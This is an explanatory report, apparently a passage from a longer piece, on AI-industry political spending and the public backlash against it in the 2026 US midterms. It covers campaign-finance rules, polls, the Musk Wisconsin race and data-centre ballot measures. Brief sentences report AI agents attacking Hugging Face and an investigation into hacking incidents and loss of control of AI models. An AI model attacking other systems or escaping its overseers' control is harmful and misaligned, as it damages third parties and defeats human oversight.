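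Foreign investors need the FCC's permission to own more than 25% of a company that controls an American broadcaster. Rupert Murdoch, who was born in Australia, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy television stations.

Buyers must report most purchases worth more than about $130 million to the antitrust authorities and then wait 30 days. A closer review of a large merger often takes about a year. The FCC must also approve the transfer of any broadcast licences and aims to decide within 180 days. This approval requirement lets the government bargain over news coverage. For example, the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS.

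Disputes over the FCC's membership could add to the uncertainty. Senator Ron Wyden argued in September 2026 that decisions by a commission of three Republicans and no Democrats would be void (Keith 2026, *Wyden*). The commission still had one Democratic member at the time. If that member left and a court agreed with Wyden, a buyer might find that an approval she had relied on was invalid.

No comparable rules cover social media. A platform needs no licence, and no law limits its share of the audience. Congress forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business, but the law it used is aimed at owners from countries it considers adversaries and would not affect an American founder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to show, so courts would probably strike down a law that required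 X to rank posts neutrally.

### Tighter limits in other countries

Some democracies limit both gifts and outside spending. The table gives approximate limits for national elections.

| Country | Gifts to parties and candidates | Spending by outside groups |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $3,500 per candidate per election; $44,300 a year to a national party committee | No limit |
| United Kingdom | No limit on gifts, but a party may spend only about £34 million on campaigning in the year before an election | Less than £600,000 in England |
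| Canada | C$1,775 a year to each party; companies may not give | About C$600,000 during the campaign |
| France | €7,500 a year to parties and €4,600 per election to candidates; companies may not give | Ban on paid political advertising for six months before an election |
| Germany | No limit for EU citizens | No limit |

In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court upheld limits on outside spending partly because they stop rich people from dominating political debate. The US Supreme Court has rejected that reason for limiting spending since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so Congress could not copy the Canadian law unless the Constitution were amended or the court reversed its position.

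An American who cannot vote in Britain may not give to a British party, but a company registered and doing business in Britain may, even if an American owns it. Newspapers reported in late 2024 that Elon Musk was considering giving $100 million to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. In July 2025 the government proposed requiring companies to earn enough in Britain or Ireland to cover their donations, and it introduced an elections bill in February 2026.

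France enforces its campaign spending limits, but slowly. Nicolas Sarkozy's presidential campaign spent almost twice the legal maximum in 2012, and his conviction did not become final until November 2025. He lost the election, but a winner could have served two full terms in that time.

The European Union has no common limit on political donations. Since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to show who paid for them and how much they cost, and it bans sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election. Meta and Google said the rules were too complicated and stopped running political advertisements in the EU, which closed off two of the main ways to spend money on a campaign.

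The European Media Freedom Act, which has applied in full since August 2025, makes news outlets reveal their owners and requires governments to assess how media mergers affect the range of available views. It does not cap how much of the media one person may own.

### Which rules reduce the amount

Canadian and French limits reduce the total that a donor can spend. Britain's limit on party spending makes extra money less useful just before an election, although a party can still spend it on staff and research in earlier years. American contribution limits mostly redirect the money, because the founder can put whatever she may not give to candidates into a super PAC the same day. The contractor ban similarly stops her company from giving but leaves her free to give. Disclosure rules don't reduce spending directly, but publicity may deter some donors.

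Merger review is the only American rule here likely to delay her by as much as a year. If she bought a broadcaster, she might have to wait through one election to influence its coverage. Limits on lobbying by former members of Congress last as long or longer, but she can avoid them by hiring other lobbyists.

Strict limits can also make any money or publicity that escapes them more valuable, because Bekkouche and colleagues found that each vote costs less where campaigns spend little. German law allows a donor from outside the EU to give a party only €1,000. But in January 2025, a month before the federal election, Musk talked with Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right AfD, for more than an hour on X in front of a large audience.

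## Public backlash: polls, ballot measures and donors who withdrew

American law lets an AI founder spend almost as much as she likes on an election, so voters may limit her influence more than judges do. But their disapproval matters only if the candidates she supports lose votes because of it. Someone who dislikes AI, or rich people paying for campaigns, may still vote for a candidate who benefits from AI money. Spending backfires when it drives away more voters than it wins over. Polls can measure dislike fairly well, but they are poor evidence of lost votes.

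### How many voters dislike AI

NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll for the 2026 midterms said AI would harm society more than help it. The poll likely surveyed more than 75,000 voters at polling places, by phone and online, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

Other polls found smaller majorities. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Half said it was good for them personally. In a March NBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Hostility may have grown between March and November, but the polls are hard to compare because they asked different questions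 of different groups.

Dislike of AI affects an election only if voters consider it when choosing a candidate. The Democratic pollster David Shor ranks 39 issues by their importance to voters. Early in 2026, his firm placed AI 29th, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue (Blue Rose Research, 2026). By October AI was 22nd, about level with crime, according to remarks by Shor in the AI newsletter thezvi. He said its importance had recently risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The newsletter links the growing attention to the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

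AI's 22nd-place ranking may mean that few people voted mainly because of it. In CNN's exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern and 32% named democracy, while only 3% named crime.

Over half of voters in the CBS exit poll called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, which seems to show a much larger effect, but a voter can have several major factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates.

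### What voters say about AI money

For the most widely reported survey on AI money, the pollster Data for Progress worked with Guardrails Action to ask more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio about candidates funded by "super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives". About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support such a candidate, including about three in five Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Guardrails Action campaigns for strict AI regulation and belongs to the same alliance as a super PAC that opposed industry-backed candidates.

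Most of this hostility may reflect a general dislike of powerful donors, with AI adding to it. In the same survey, about 85% of voters were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms, while about 72% were concerned about money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby.

Groups that commission polls usually publish results that help their cause. During Alex Bores's New York primary, the AI super PAC networks each gave the newsletter Transformer a poll suggesting that their own ads were working. The results differed starkly, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

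Even an impartial pollster would probably get an exaggerated answer to the question about AI money. Respondents learn from the question where the money came from, which they might otherwise never find out, and they don't have to weigh it against party, abortion or food prices. Some of those who said "less likely" would never have voted for the candidate anyway, as with an Ohio Democrat asked about a Republican.

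In the spring, few Americans knew about the spending. Newsmax reports that when Politico polled 2,035 adults in April, nearly half (48%) knew of the National Rifle Association, but only 9% knew of Leading the Future and 3% knew of Fairshake. (The polling firm, Public First, shares its name with the super PAC network that opposes Leading the Future.) More people had probably heard of the AI groups by November, after months of attacks on them.

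### Experiments that reveal the donors

Experiments can test how people respond to information about donors instead of asking them to predict their response. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) showed participants an attack ad from an outside group and told some of them who had funded it. Those who learned about the donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack than those who saw only the ad.

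*Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, 2015) compared attack advertisements from a candidate and from an unknown group. The group's advertisement worked better than the candidate's when its donors were secret, but only about as well once participants knew about the donors.

In both experiments, disclosure made an advertisement less useful to its donors, but the effect was much smaller than the one three-quarters of voters predicted for themselves, because an advertisement can lose some of its power and still gain votes. Neither experiment tested AI donors, who may be less popular than the donors in these studies. But the participants received the information directly, while a real voter might have to look it up. Dowling and Wichowsky's later paper, *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), found that many voters don't connect a candidate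 with attacks that outside groups make on her behalf.

A small backlash could still cancel out the votes the money wins. At Sides and colleagues' price per vote, AI groups' spending on Darline Graham in South Carolina would have won her about 24,000 votes. The spending would have hurt her overall if it had made more than 24,000 of her supporters switch to her opponent. If two million people voted and a third of them knew about the money, 24,000 would be about one in 28 of those who knew. Nobody has measured whether that many switched, and a poll of ordinary size could not reliably detect a shift that small.

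Opponents have good reason to tell voters about AI companies' political spending. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat who wants stricter AI rules, told Politico that his party's best approach was to make that spending an issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, costing an estimated $60 million. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for being backed by AI super PACs.

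Tech Oversight argues that campaigns would not have paid for these advertisements unless their own tests had shown the message worked. That is reasonable evidence that criticism of technology companies won votes, though the group campaigns against those companies. Most of the advertisements linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or corruption, so their success would not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money.

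### Musk in Wisconsin

The clearest case of a campaign against a donor was Wisconsin's supreme court election on 1 April 2025, which decided whether liberals kept their majority on the court. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative, Brad Schimel. Two days before the vote, Musk held a rally in Green Bay and gave two people cheques for $1 million each. Democrats made Musk the main target of their campaign for the liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, who won by 10 points.

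Turnout was a record for a Wisconsin spring election without a presidential primary, but that does not by itself show that Musk brought out voters against his own candidate. The previous race for the court, in April 2023, is a useful comparison because Musk played no major part in it.

| Election | Votes for the liberal | Votes for the conservative | Liberal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.02 million | 0.82 million | 11 points |
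| April 2025 | 1.30 million | 1.06 million | 10 points |

The liberal vote rose by about 27% from 2023 and the conservative vote by about 30%, so Crawford's percentage lead was slightly smaller than the liberal candidate's had been in 2023. Her lead should have been larger if Musk had mainly mobilised his opponents.

The margins may have been similar because two large effects cancelled out. Musk's money paid for canvassers and advertisements that may have brought out conservatives, while his presence may have brought out liberals. Political conditions had also changed since 2023, when abortion dominated the race. By 2025, Trump was back in office and Musk was cutting federal agencies, which gave Democrats a reason to vote regardless of Musk's donations. The results suggest that Musk got little for his $20 million, but they don't show that he caused Schimel's loss.

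### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters could reject the AI industry's plans directly. The side favouring limits on data centres won 40 of 41 local votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

| Result on 3 November | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full or partial ban | 17 |
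| Voters approved another limit or a statement of opposition | 10 |
| Voters defeated a measure favourable to data centres | 13 |
| Voters defeated a proposed limit | 1 |

Other published totals differ because they cover different dates and lists. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gave an early figure of at least 33 places, using a tracker from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) put Redbud's count at 44 measures.

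Redbud Consulting and Ballotpedia seem to agree about Ohio. FOX 2 Detroit counts 21 restrictions there, and Ballotpedia lists 15 limits that Ohioans approved and six measures favourable to data centres that they defeated. Redbud's tracker counts such defeats as votes for restriction (*Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026), so its four extra measures are probably in other states.

NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities can't come from Ballotpedia's list. Four of the 40 votes on that list took place in Wilmington, Ohio, so it covers at most 37 communities.

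Voters had also favoured limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year, bringing the total to 46 of 47 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures that allow up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre, making the total 46 of 49. Builders were already at work on the site (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

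The one exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, where the council had already approved a large data centre. Voters there rejected stricter reviews of future projects by 325 to 105, and the mayor objected to descriptions of the vote as a referendum on data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). People may be more willing to accept a project that is already going ahead, or opponents may see less point in voting against it.

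Kalla and Broockman's theory suggests that money should work unusually well on ballot measures, because voters have no party labels to guide them. Data Center Resistance, which opposes the projects, says the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). If that is even roughly right, money failed in one of the settings where it should have worked best. Voters may already have had firm opinions, since the measures concerned their electricity bills, water and land.

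These votes measure opposition to data centres, not to political spending by AI companies. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that the opposition was hard to link directly to candidates' defeats because voters also cared about living costs and taxes.

Some of the measures will also have little immediate effect. Nine of the 40 were non-binding. Many of the others apply only to projects above a certain size or only for a limited period, and state law often protects projects already approved, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

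Residents of one township in Adams County, Ohio, won new zoning powers on 3 November and then asked their trustees for a one-year halt to large data centres. The trustees took no action, and Amazon's lawyers gave notice that it would seek permission to continue its project under the new rules. WCPO's *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting* (2026) describes residents shouting insults as the trustees left by the back door.

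### Donors who stopped giving

Backlash can also reduce spending by making it unpleasant for donors. NDTV Profit reports that Greg Brockman withdrew his second $25 million from Leading the Future amid strong objections from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. That was almost half of what the network spent on the midterms.

Employees can put more pressure on an AI executive than most voters can, because the company depends on researchers whom rivals would hire. These researchers may also care more about AI policy than the average voter does.

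Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He had already stopped giving to Fairshake in 2024 over its campaign against Sherrod Brown. Both decisions seem to have been as much about his party as about AI. He has since started a project to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

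Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported the remark on 5 October, a month before the election, so Altman can't have based it on the results. He also had reason to distance his company from a group that OpenAI's president had funded.

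Sledge links the AI networks' change of tactics before the general election to the backlash. That is plausible, but Leading the Future had always preferred primaries, and its allies returned to a close general-election race in South Carolina.

Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has asked all Democrats to reject donations from AI billionaires. If many did so, donors would lose access to politicians as well as votes, though candidates cannot stop super PACs from advertising on their behalf.

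### Investigations by the new majority

Miller and colleagues report that after the election Casar urged House Democrats to put protecting the public from AI billionaires near the top of their agenda. The subpoenas Senator Ed Markey promised must wait until Democrats take over the committees in January 2027. Committees could then force executives to testify and hand over documents, including records of gifts that dark-money groups don't have to publish.

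The current investigations of AI companies are about their technology. According to thezvi, California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents and loss of control of their models. Both investigations began before the midterms and would probably have happened without political spending. They may still make that spending less effective, because lawmakers have less reason to help a company whose systems have attacked another business.

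### Money that voters don't see

Much political money never provokes a public reaction because few people hear about it. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Dowling and Wichowsky's experiment suggests that this secrecy is valuable to donors. It is also risky, because a donation exposed by a leak or subpoena could look worse than one disclosed from the start.

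Companies have to report their lobbying, but the reports don't give voters a candidate to vote against. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, hoped to work with communities to remove their bans and wanted a statewide policy framework. A state law that overrode local rules could undo some of the November results, although Ohio's constitution gives cities some powers of their own. The state legislature would probably negotiate it with far less public attention than the ballot measures received.

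While public attention lasts, it can give people access to lawmakers that money cannot. Nate Soares, who warns that AI could cause human extinction, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, about six members of Congress came to a meeting he had planned with one. They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do.

Public attention to AI may fade before Congress passes a law. The crypto industry won the GENIUS Act less than three years after the collapse of FTX. A wealthy donor can similarly wait for voters to lose interest in AI. Waiting would be less useful if AI systems keep causing serious incidents, or if people keep blaming data centres for their electricity bills.
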